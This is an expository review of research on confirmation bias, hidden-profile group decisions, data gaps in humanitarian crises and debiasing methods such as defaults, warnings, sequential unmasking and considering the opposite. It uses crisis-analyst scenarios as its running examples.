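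These simulations do not model time, but Hyland and Albarracin argue that people find it easier to change a belief in several small steps than all at once. An analyst who learns at 9:00 that B's clinics barely report can lower their confidence in the ranking gradually over the morning. If they learn it at 11:50, they have to make the whole change immediately or send the ranking as it is.

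## How groups notice a data problem and then drop it

Several people usually work on a minister's ranking, each with part of the data, and any of them can point out a gap. But one member's awareness of a gap changes the group's conclusion only if that person speaks up, the others give the gap enough weight, and somebody repairs the data.

### A hidden profile in miniature

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with a group of three people who must choose between options A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

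| Person | Facts known for A | Facts known for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | 7 facts | 4 facts |

All three arrive preferring B because each knows four facts in its favor and only three in favor of A, although their combined facts favor A. They would discover this if they listed everything they knew. Stasser and Titus expected that most groups would not do so, partly because people tend to recall and argue for facts that support their current preference.

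A is also at a disadvantage because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, against 30% for a fact that only one person knows. On average, the group hears 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 for A, so B is slightly ahead even if nobody argues unfairly. A gets ahead only if people mention more than about 38% of what they know.

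To test their prediction, Stasser and Titus had students read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each, while all three had four bad points. When everyone had read the full descriptions, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. In the remaining groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. Only 7 of the 38 groups that reached a decision (18%) chose A.

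These students had some awareness of the data bias, because the experimenters had told them that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know things they did not. Discussion still didn't correct the bias. Among students with partial descriptions, support for A fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after it in one version of the experiment, and from 21% to 17% in another. Across all conditions, 52 of 56 groups chose the candidate who started with the most supporters or one of two who tied for the most. However, the students had handed in their descriptions and had to argue from memory, whereas analysts can look at their files.

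The working paper *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) lists seven replications of this basic result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. If this is a ratio of odds, as is common for yes-or-no outcomes, about 33% of hidden-profile groups would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve. If it is a ratio of probabilities, only 10% would. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the worse option most of the time even when they had a common goal and financial incentives to get the answer right.

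Getting people to share more would not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants one group member's share of the information, then a written discussion in which the group exchanged everything. Participants now had all the facts and no colleagues to please, yet they hardly ever found the best option. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to people judging new information by how well it fits the preference they already have. An analyst who has ranked district A first may therefore read a colleague's figures for district B and still discount them.

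### Deadlines in groups

The evidence on time pressure in hidden-profile groups is mixed. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, describes an experiment by Janice Kelly and Steven Karau in which groups of three had to choose the better of two cholesterol drugs. Time pressure led to worse choices when members mildly preferred the wrong drug beforehand. It seemed to help when they strongly preferred it, though this result only approached statistical significance. Karau found nearly the reverse in his dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, where time pressure led to worse choices only when members strongly agreed on the wrong drug.

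The first experiment was a poor test of deadlines because Kelly and Karau only asked the hurried groups to imagine that they had to decide quickly, and no group reported feeling much pressure. Bowman manipulated time pressure more strongly and had groups start with a strong preference for the wrong drug, and those with more time chose the right drug more often. On balance, a deadline probably makes a hidden profile harder to solve. The review *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012) also concludes that time pressure generally impairs group performance by limiting people's capacity to think.

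Groups do better if they can see who knows what. In Bowman's experiment, groups that kept information sheets during the discussion, with marks showing which facts only one member had, chose the right drug more often than groups with unmarked sheets or none. Similar labels also improved decisions in Karau's dissertation. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), which appears to describe Bowman's experiment, also reports that groups with sheets discussed unshared facts more than shared ones, especially when they had time.

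Karau and Kelly explain the mixed results by proposing that time pressure narrows attention to whatever seems most central to the task. This could help a group if the crucial fact is also the most prominent one. In a crisis team, the map due at noon is probably the most prominent thing, and merging files may look like a distraction from it. Hospital doctors describe a similar problem in *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, where one resident said of the morning's schedule, "Your time will not allow you to argue".

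### How a known flaw drops out of the discussion

The crisis analysts in The Hague had advantages that most hidden-profile groups lack. They kept their files throughout, and they found out early that the files differed. Forgetting to mention the problem therefore cannot explain why they never corrected it. The notes taken by Paulus and colleagues allow one to follow the problem from discovery to neglect, but some of the links are inferred:

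| Step | What the researchers observed | What one has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| One file becomes the shared source | A member uploaded an incomplete file, and the others worked from it | They came to treat the file as complete |
| Doubts lead to no assignment | Analysts suggested merging the data, and groups later assigned members to make maps and tables | Nobody was responsible for the merging |
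| The caveat loses its detail in the handover | An analyst told decision-makers that members had different datasets, and colleagues with the missing records added nothing | The decision-makers did not realise that the group could fill the gap |
| Talk turns to allocation | Discussion of the data's limits declined, while allocation strategy rose to 35% of activity in the third quarter-hour | Planning crowded out the correction |

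The caveat did reach the decision-makers, so a simple story in which analysts hide the flaw would be wrong. What got lost was the information needed to act on it. "We had different datasets" is true, but it gives the listener no task. "The other three months for Niprusxem are on laptops in this room, and merging them will take twenty minutes" would have given the decision-makers a choice between waiting and going ahead. (The twenty minutes are a guess.)

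Paulus and colleagues suggest that groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for protecting a group's unity at the expense of critical thinking, could explain why people with the missing records kept quiet. But this fits badly with the rest of the meeting, in which analysts openly criticised their own data and decision-makers challenged them from the start. Perhaps each analyst assumed that a colleague was dealing with the problem. The researchers did not ask participants why they stayed silent, so neither explanation has much support.

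The order of a briefing may matter too. Jarrett (2010) describes research by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which groups that began by exchanging preferences paid less attention to the information each member contributed. If analysts open with a map of recommended districts, the decision-makers may form a preference before they hear about the missing cases. Describing the missing cases first takes no extra time, though researchers have yet to test this order in a crisis briefing.

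### How organisations reinforce one another's gaps

In a real crisis, the missing records may be in another organisation's office, or nobody may have been able to collect them. For their study of the humanitarian response in Yemen, Paulus and colleagues interviewed 25 managers and analysts in early 2021, 20 of them from response organisations and five from donors. They also examined 47 reports and datasets. They found four kinds of data bias:

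- Political bias comes from pressure by authorities, donors and aid agencies' own leaders. One interviewee described reworking figures 17 times because donors or agency leaders did not like the results.
- Accessibility bias arises where staff cannot travel safely or get a permit. According to another interviewee, organisations had carried out that year's main food-security assessment only in the south, home to about 30% of the population.
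- Topical bias leaves out whole subjects. Authorities made organisations remove survey questions about sexual violence and the recruitment of children as soldiers.
- Sampling bias comes from questioning an unrepresentative group. In one assessment of displaced people and their neighbours, 87% of the 53 respondents were men.

Many people who worked with this data could describe its flaws in detail, but correcting them was often beyond their power or against their interests. An organisation that defies the authorities may lose its permit to work. Some interviewees also mentioned concerns about reputation, and in one of the study's examples, an organisation left errors uncorrected because it feared exposing its own shortcomings. The analysts in The Hague faced different obstacles, since they could have fixed the case counts without anyone's permission.

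Paulus and colleagues describe a cycle that keeps such gaps in place:

1. Field organisations collect data on the places and subjects for which they have money and access.
2. Their headquarters turn this data into reports and use them to brief donors.
3. Donors give money to the problems with the strongest evidence.
4. Field organisations use the money to collect more data on the same problems.

The cycle is hard to break in the case of sexual violence. An organisation needs shelters and psychological support for the people who come forward before it can document the violence. Donors hesitate to pay for these services without evidence, which the organisation cannot gather without the money.

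Suppose that hunger and violence affect equal numbers of people, but 80 survey teams ask about hunger and 20 about violence. If each team records ten cases, the reports will show 800 cases of hunger and 200 of violence. Donors who divide next year's teams in proportion to recorded cases will again send 80 and 20, so the error persists and each year's figures seem to confirm the last. If donors favour the leading problem more than proportionally, the error grows. For example, if they sent 90 teams to ask about hunger and 10 about violence, the next reports would show 900 cases of hunger and 100 of violence.

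The study gives good evidence that all four kinds of data bias occur. The interviewers asked about "challenges" and "issues" without using the word "bias", so they did not lead people to the answer. The evidence for the cycle is weaker. Paulus and colleagues cite three interviewees who said that donors pay for data on their own priorities, and two who mentioned donors' demand for evidence. The researchers did not follow a dataset through successive rounds of funding, so the reinforcement is a plausible inference.

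### Does deliberation help?

Group discussion can improve decisions. *Process gains in group decision making* found that groups solved hidden profiles better than expected from their members' average performance before the discussion, though they still fell short of their potential. Discussion might also help when everyone has the same data and the difficulty is reading it fairly.

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, studied this second problem among staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. In a survey of 2,878 people, some staff saw results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but the cream looks effective if one compares just 223 with 107. Other staff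 saw the same four numbers as the results of a study on whether raising the minimum wage increases the incomes of the poor. The researchers also swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the right answer varied.

Staff answered correctly 65% of the time about the cream but only 45% about the minimum wage. Their politics affected only their answers about the wage. When the data showed that incomes fell, the strongest supporters of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed that incomes rose, the strongest supporters of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly than the neutral group. These gaps are modest, and much of the 20-point difference between the two questions may come from the wage question being harder to follow.

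Banuri and colleagues then tested deliberation, but only on economists from the UK department. At a staff retreat, 81 of them answered a question alone in the morning. In the afternoon, 39 pairs discussed the same question and answered it again. Accuracy rose by 12%. The researchers point out that the economists may have improved simply because they had seen the question before, and no one answered alone twice for comparison.

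Discussion also improved accuracy less than it could have. If each person had an even chance of being right and could always convince a mistaken partner, accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%. Discussion did not help on another question, in which people took more risks when the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. Banuri and colleagues suspect that deliberation works best when there is a right answer that people recognise once they hear it. Discussion may therefore help more with merging case counts, which has such an answer, than with deciding how much uncertainty to accept.

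### Real dissent and appointed critics

Stasser and Titus found that groups whose members disagreed at the start did no better than groups whose members already agreed, although the researchers had expected disagreement to help. In one version of their experiment, they distributed the facts so that some members would prefer candidate B and others C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose information favoured B throughout, though the difference was not significant.

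A larger experiment reached the opposite result. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job applicants. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong applicant hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if nobody preferred the right applicant at first, and better still if one member did. The groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively, which explained most of the benefit. Judges seem to respond to disagreement as well. Banuri and colleagues cite research by Cass Sunstein showing that judges vote less ideologically on politically mixed panels than on panels that share their politics.

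A manager who cannot find a real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preference. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which might make members less willing to carry out the decision. The researchers warn that the technique may help less when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a group needs it most.

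Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). Their 201 participants, who were employees and managers, worked in groups of three and chose further information after a preliminary decision. Some groups agreed from the start and others were divided, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced selective exposure more than the devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be part of the reason, since a colleague's honest disagreement gives people grounds to doubt their own judgement, while they can dismiss an appointed critic as playing a part.

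The workshop in The Hague shows another limit of appointed critics. Paulus and colleagues say that the decision-makers acted as devil's advocates without being asked, and their questions quickly exposed gaps in the data. But asking why an area of the map is empty does not get the data files merged. A devil's advocate would need the authority to delay the map until someone has checked the answer, or at least to name the person who must check it.

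Real dissent might not have arisen there either. Lemau came first in every file for Noruwi, so analysts who compared rankings by total cases would have agreed on the wrong district. Their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation, although they all had the same records for Lemau and each lacked three of the four months for Niprusxem. Someone would have had to rank the districts differently, for instance by the latest month's cases, to produce a useful disagreement.

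## Warnings about bias compared with defaults

A crisis information system can easily print a warning beside every dataset. Suppose the analyst who put district A at the top of the ranking reads a warning that people tend to look for evidence that supports their own decisions. The analyst will probably agree, but may still spend the next hour collecting figures on A.

### Why a warning seems meant for other people

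In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the bias blind spot. They asked people how strongly various biases affected themselves and others, and people generally rated themselves as less biased. In a follow-up study that comes close to testing warnings, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of the tendency to do so, then judged whether it had affected their ratings. Most insisted that their ratings were accurate.

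Pronin attributes this to introspection. People check themselves for bias by looking for a biased motive in their own thoughts, and they rarely find one because biases work largely outside awareness. They judge other people by their behavior. The analyst remembers wanting to help the worst-hit district and doesn't remember wanting to defend a ranking. A colleague who sees the analyst's seven requests for figures on A and one for figures on B may conclude that the analyst was defending the ranking.

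Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this explanation in 2007. The blind spot persisted even when observers could read the thoughts of the person they were judging, so lack of access to other people's thoughts is not its only cause. Participants believed that they should rely on introspection but their peers should not. They stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much of human judgement happens outside awareness. A warning might therefore work better if it explained why introspection fails instead of just naming a bias.

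Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger bias blind spot, and that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. So making an analyst more modest would not necessarily make their search fairer.

Crisis experts have the blind spot too. Paulus and colleagues surveyed members of the public, government and non-profit workers, and crisis experts online. They described eight biases and asked participants how much each one affected their own decisions and other people's. All three groups rated themselves as less biased than others.

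The researchers conclude that the experts' blind spot was smaller than the public's, but their figures suggest the opposite. According to their table, they subtracted each person's rating of others from their self-rating, so a larger blind spot gives a lower score. The experts had the lowest scores, with an average rank of 136 against 278 for the public. Dividing each group's z-value by the square root of its size also gives an effect size (r) of 0.82 for the experts, 0.69 for the workers and 0.33 for the public. Unless the table mislabels the subtraction, the most experienced group was the most convinced that bias affects other people more than themselves. Some of the experts may have been right, since they could have been comparing themselves with novices when they rated "other people".

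A warning can also fail when people seek confirmation deliberately. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had people choose between two information sources with opposite biases, then guess which of two states was true. People who chose the worse source were most often following a rule of picking the one biased towards what they already believed. Their answers to a later survey suggest that they followed such rules deliberately and thought them sensible. These people would already know that they seek confirmation, so they would need to learn why it is a mistake in the situation at hand.

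### Food or shelter

The closest test of warnings on data with a known bias is the online experiment in Paulus's dissertation, which was under review at a journal when he submitted it. In February 2022 he recruited 1,040 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $1.50 each. He excluded 434 who finished in under two minutes, which left 606, most of them from the United States. The experiment ran as follows:

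1. Participants imagined managing an aid organisation in a country at war. They had to give priority to either food or shelter before any data was available.
2. Some days later in the story, two datasets arrived, each with five recommendations. One dataset supported the participant's choice and the other opposed it.
3. Participants rated how important each recommendation was for a briefing to headquarters, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).
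4. They chose between food and shelter again.

The opposing dataset always covered all 100 districts. The supporting dataset covered 80 districts for half of the participants (a weak data bias) and 20 for the other half (a strong one). The screen showed these numbers, so all participants had the information needed to recognise the data bias.

Paulus also divided participants into three groups. One received no help. A second saw a warning under the supporting dataset, which explained confirmation bias and suggested that the other dataset might help them adjust their decision. For the third, the form already contained ratings of 1 for every supporting recommendation and 5 for every opposing one, and participants could change them. (An appendix gives these ratings the other way round, presumably by mistake, because the results would then make little sense.)

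The measure of confirmation bias was a participant's average rating of the supporting recommendations minus their average rating of the opposing ones. It can range from −4 to 4. Paulus reports the differences between groups but not the averages, which one can reconstruct from the sums of squares in his analysis:

| Group | People | Average score (reconstructed) | Difference from no help |
|---|---|---|---|
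| No help | 226 | 0.09 | |
| Warning | 190 | 0.13 | +0.04 |
| Default | 190 | −0.45 | −0.54 |

The default lowered the score by 0.54 points (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.81), a little under half a standard deviation. The warning made no significant difference. Paulus writes that the warned group scored slightly lower than the group without help, but the signs in his table indicate that it scored slightly higher. The confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a reduction of 0.23 points to an increase of 0.32, so the warning could have had a small benefit, but probably a smaller one than the default's.

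Paulus suggests that the warning overburdened people who were already dealing with an unfamiliar scenario and contradictory data. A simpler explanation, based on the reconstructed averages, is that there was little bias for a warning against favouring one's own choice to reduce. Without help, people rated the two sides almost equally on average, and their score of 0.09 is too close to zero to count as evidence of confirmation bias.

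Their ratings were still poor, but for a different reason. Participants gave the partial and complete datasets about equal weight. If both datasets measure the same needs, the complete one contains everything in the partial one, so a reader who has both should rely on the complete one, and that reader's score would be strongly negative. This is true whether the partial dataset covers most of the districts or only a few. Suppose food is the main need in 55 of the 100 districts and shelter in 45. A dataset covering 80 districts could favour shelter by 45 to 35 if all 20 missing districts need food, and one covering 20 could favour shelter by 12 to 8.

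The strength of the data bias made no significant difference either (p = .484). By a rough calculation, scores under weak and strong data bias differed by only about 0.07 points. A careful reader would also treat the two cases alike, so this is not a mistake in itself. But people who were adjusting for coverage, even crudely, would surely have distrusted a dataset from 20 districts more than one from 80. The result looks more like the neglect of missing data that Enke found. The warning named confirmation bias and did not mention coverage, so it drew attention away from the more serious error.

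The experiment had no group that received two complete datasets, so it cannot rule out that people favoured their own choice but also marked down the partial dataset by a similar amount, so that the two effects cancelled out. But it is hard to see why they would mark it down by the same amount for 20 districts as for 80.

### Compliance or better judgement

The default filled in the same ratings that Paulus used to measure bias. A participant who accepted all ten would score −4, the best possible result, even without reading any recommendations. If 25 of the 190 people in the default group did this and the other 165 rated like the group without help, the average would be −0.45, matching the table. About one person in eight leaving the default ratings unchanged could therefore explain the whole effect. Paulus does not report how many did. Excluding the fastest participants should have removed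 some of them, but the remaining participants still took only about four minutes on average for the whole experiment.

Participants may also have treated the default as an anchor, moving most of the ratings part of the way back but stopping too soon. Or they may have taken the default as advice from somebody who knew more. Relying on that advice could be sensible, but it does not teach an analyst to judge a dataset by its coverage, so the analyst would be no better prepared for the next dataset if it arrived without default ratings.

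The final choice between food and shelter would be a better measure, because the default did not fill it in. Paulus found that people with lower confirmation scores were more likely to switch. His regression puts the chance of switching at 18% for a score of 1, 30% for 0 and 45% for −1, and implies that about a third of all participants switched. But this is a correlation across the whole sample, and the decision may explain the ratings, because someone who has decided to switch will naturally rate the opposing recommendations higher.

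The key comparison is whether more people switched in the default group than in the group without help, which the dissertation does not report. If the lower scores had the same meaning in both groups, we would expect about 37% to switch with the default and 29% without it. If the lower scores came from untouched forms, the gap could be zero. The raw data would show whether more people switched with the default.

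The urgency was also imaginary, since participants read that they were under pressure but had no time limit, and nothing depended on their answer. A real deadline could make a default more influential, whether good or bad, because experiments by Swaroop and colleagues suggest that hurried people rely on an answer that is already available.

In the experiment, Paulus knew which dataset was complete because he had invented both. Someone who sets defaults for a real crisis has to find out which data are complete, and may be working from the same flawed reports as the analyst. In The Hague, a designer who knew that each file lacked three months of cases for Niprusxem could have merged the files, which would have helped far more than a low default rating.

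Defaults based on coverage would at least be easy to automate, because the software could give a dataset from 20 districts a lower starting rating than one from 100 without anyone needing to know which conclusion is right. However, complete coverage doesn't guarantee good data. In Yemen, for example, political pressure shaped the figures that some organisations published. A dataset that the authorities had approved for every district could start with the top rating, while an honest survey of 60 districts started lower. A default that mistakes coverage for quality would affect everyone who uses the system, rather than the single ranking an analyst would misjudge by making the same mistake.

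### Warnings on search results

Paulus expected his warning to work because an earlier experiment on web search had found a benefit. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, showed 328 people search results on one of four debated topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each page had twelve results, six for each side. For some participants, the researchers hid the results that moderately or strongly agreed with the participant's opinion behind a warning about confirmation bias. These participants could still see a hidden result by clicking a button to say they were aware of the risk.

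People clicked on fewer of the hidden results and on more results that opposed their opinion. But this treatment combined a warning with a default, because the results stayed hidden unless the user clicked to show them. People may have heeded the warning, or they may have avoided the extra click. Rieger and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which.

They separated the two in a follow-up with 307 people, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*. Some participants now saw the warning above a result that was fully visible. The researchers also put warnings on randomly chosen results, many of which would not have reinforced the participant's opinion at all. The effects on clicks were as follows:

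| Treatment | On results that agree with the user | On random results |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, result hidden | Fewer clicks | Fewer clicks |
| Warning, result visible | Fewer clicks | No reduction |

The random results provide a check that Paulus's experiment lacks. People avoided hidden results whether or not the warning was accurate, as one would expect if they were complying with it. When they could see the result, they reacted only to accurate warnings, so they seem to have compared the warning with the content. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people and call for measures that strengthen users' own thinking. Paulus recommends defaults over warnings.

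The comparison is slightly unfair to hiding, because people who saw only a warning could not check it. It was reasonable for them to believe it, and they may have thought about it as carefully as everyone else. In Paulus's experiment, by contrast, participants could see the coverage of both datasets and judge whether the default ratings made sense.

A warning may have worked in web search but not in the food-or-shelter task for several reasons. Rieger and colleagues chose topics on which many people have strong opinions, such as school uniforms, so there was more bias to reduce. Their warnings also marked individual results, and participants could respond by clicking on a different one. Paulus's participants had to decide how much less important a recommendation was because its dataset left out some districts. The studies also measured different kinds of bias, since clicks reflect how people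 search for information and Paulus's ratings reflect how they weigh it. That participants clicked on fewer results matching their opinions also doesn't show that they reached better conclusions.

### Awareness training after a retraction

Research on belief perseverance after a retraction provides better evidence that awareness can change conclusions. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, asked 366 people whether firefighters who take risks are more successful than cautious ones. Participants then read about a study which found that risk-takers are more successful, and soon afterwards learned that the study was invented. The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale before the false study, after it, after the retraction, and after a final text.

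One group read a short "awareness training" text, which explained belief perseverance, gave an example and warned against it. Another group read three arguments for the opposite view, that cautious firefighters do better. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, repeated the experiment with 876 people and a more realistic topic, using a fabricated article that claimed companies are more productive when employees work remotely. This time some participants received both the training and the counterarguments. The table shows how far people's opinions were from their starting point, so zero means that, on average, the false information no longer had any effect.

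| Topic and final text | Distance after the retraction | Distance after the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, control | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Firefighters, awareness training | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Firefighters, counterarguments | 1.41 | −0.12 |
| Remote work, control | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| Remote work, awareness training | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Remote work, counterarguments | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Remote work, both | 1.29 | 0.11 |

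Awareness training removed about 40% of the remaining effect in both experiments. Compared with the control groups, the benefit was d = 0.44 in the firefighter experiment and d = 0.63 in the remote-work experiment. The training worked equally well whether it used an everyday example or the discredited claim that a vaccine causes autism. Counterarguments worked considerably better than training, and combining the two worked best (d = 1.45). But training takes less work to prepare, because the same text can be used for any topic.

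Besides describing a bias, the first version of the training included a reminder that the study was invented and a statement that it should therefore not influence people's opinions, which is close to a plain instruction to be unbiased. The control group received no such reminder, so some of the benefit may come from hearing the retraction twice. Siebert and Siebert acknowledge that participants could also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, but cite evidence that this rarely distorts online experiments.

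These results conflict with Paulus's less than they seem to. Siebert and Siebert analysed only people who had shown the bias, 251 of the 366 in the first experiment and 364 of the 876 in the second. Paulus tested his warning on everyone, including people who had no bias to correct, so a warning that helped the biased participants would have looked weaker in his average.

The retraction also made the correction much easier. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, participants knew which way to adjust and how far, because the study was worthless and they only had to return to their earlier opinion. They also had no decision of their own to defend. But an analyst who learns that B under-reports has no earlier, unbiased estimate to return to. In a crisis, awareness training may be most useful when somebody withdraws a figure completely, for instance because a laboratory mixed up its samples.

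All of these experiments measured the effect of a warning within minutes. Capillera (2025), in *Selective Information Processing*, has registered a field trial with the Bavarian interior ministry that should provide evidence from a more natural setting. The trial is due to run until the end of 2027 and will test whether interactive debiasing exercises on an anti-disinformation website change what people read and how they process it.

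### Hiding what could bias a first judgement

Forensic scientists have developed another way to change the presentation of evidence. A fingerprint or DNA examiner who already knows the suspect's profile may see it in an ambiguous trace from the crime scene. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008 that DNA examiners should interpret the trace first. Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, and his colleagues developed this into linear sequential unmasking in 2015:

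1. The examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene, and records its features and how certain they are.
2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's sample and compare the two.
3. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits set in advance, and must keep a record of the change.

The procedure is "linear" because the examiner works only from the trace to the suspect. It doesn't require examiners to notice or resist their own bias, so it matters less if they can't see it. Colleagues can also check the record instead of relying on the examiner's memory of how they reasoned.

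Dror and Greg Hampikian illustrated the problem in 2011 with DNA evidence from a real rape case. The original examiners knew that another man had implicated the suspect, and they concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same evidence to 17 other examiners without this background. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while twelve excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may well explain the difference, but the 17 also disagreed with one another, and no second group received the background. The study supports hiding irrelevant information more than it tests the full procedure.

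A crisis information system could use the same idea for the food-or-shelter task. It would first show that one dataset covers 20 districts and the other 100, and have the user rate how much weight each deserves. It would reveal which dataset favours food only after recording the rating. The designer would need to decide what to hide, but wouldn't need to know which dataset is right. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka also proposed extending the idea to decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. They recommend presenting the more objective and relevant information first and the information most likely to bias people later.

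For the analyst, this would mean examining reporting rates before case counts. The analyst could write down that a district with less than half of its clinics reporting needs a check before anyone ranks it, and then open the counts. This takes a few minutes, but somebody has to hold the counts back, which is hard in a small team where the analyst also collects the data. The method also can't reveal a gap nobody has recorded, such as the missing bed numbers in The Hague.

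The order of the steps also matters, because the procedure deliberately has people form a first judgement, which they then tend to defend. This helps if they first commit to a standard for good data, but it could make matters worse if they see the skewed data first. The analysts in The Hague started with case counts, but they could have started with a list of the months each file covered.

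## Considering the opposite

An analyst who has been warned about confirmation bias still has to work out how to avoid it. If they look for the bias in their own thoughts, they will usually find nothing and carry on as before. Considering the opposite means asking what would be true, or what evidence would exist, if one's present view were wrong. For example, the analyst who ranked district A first could ask how district B might be worse hit and still report fewer cases. They can answer (perhaps B's clinics miss most of their patients) without first accepting that they are biased.

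### Being fair and considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave the best-known demonstration of the technique in *Considering the opposite*. They argued that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. They tested the idea in two experiments with 150 people in total.

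The first experiment built on a 1979 study of supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Participants read about two pieces of research, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The researchers varied which conclusion came from comparing murder rates before and after states introduced the penalty, and which came from comparing neighbouring states with and without it. Regardless of the method, both groups found the research that agreed with them more convincing, and both said that reading the evidence had strengthened their original view.

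In 1984, Lord and colleagues repeated the procedure with two sets of instructions, which Stafford quotes in *How to overcome bias* (2017). They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a fair and impartial judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study just as highly, or just as poorly, if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result.

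In the 1979 materials, for example, one study found that murder rates fell in 11 of 14 states after they adopted the death penalty. A supporter of the death penalty might call the study well designed. If the supporter then imagines that rates rose in 11 states instead, they might object that other things could have changed in the meantime. That objection applies equally to the original result, so the supporter has found a weakness they had overlooked.

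People who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original study. Supporters of the death penalty thought the evidence supported it, and opponents thought the evidence favoured abolition. People who considered the opposite did not rate the study that supported their view more highly, and their views did not become more extreme.

The second experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, for instance by choosing questions to find out whether a stranger is an extravert. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite through explicit instructions or through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than asking people to be fair. However, a question that fits the hypothesis may be only a positive test, so the second experiment is weaker evidence about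 confirmation bias than the first.

A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain why the instruction to consider the opposite worked better than the instruction to be fair. The instruction to be fair made the desired behaviour more obvious, so participants who wanted to please should have responded to it at least as strongly.

Stafford's conclusion that people already want to find the truth and only lack a good method goes a little too far. An instruction to be fair may not change people's motives, because those who think they are already fair will believe they are following it. The experiment does show that asking people to be fair is a poor remedy for the bias, whatever its cause.

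Paying people does not seem to give them the missing method either. *Reducing the causal illusion* reports that financial incentives failed to stop people from seeing a causal link where none existed. People who try to heal as many imaginary patients as possible give the treatment often, so they rarely see what happens without it. An analyst who wants to be right but asks only about district A has the same problem.

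Later research casts doubt on one part of the death-penalty result. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* explains that people often say their views have become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but studies that measured their actual attitudes did not find this. If anything, attitudes became more moderate. Considering the opposite may therefore have prevented a change that existed mainly in how people described themselves. Its effect on how they rated the studies is more relevant to an analyst who has to judge reports.

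### Listing reasons against one's own view

In 1997, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff reported experiments in which students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute and tried to negotiate a settlement. Each side tended to overestimate the strength of its own case, even though the roles were assigned at random. Telling participants about this bias did not help them agree, and they mainly expected it in their opponents.

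The researchers then told participants that the bias could come from not thinking about the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without the exercise. Participants also read about the bias, so the list may not explain the whole drop, but reading about the bias had little effect on its own.

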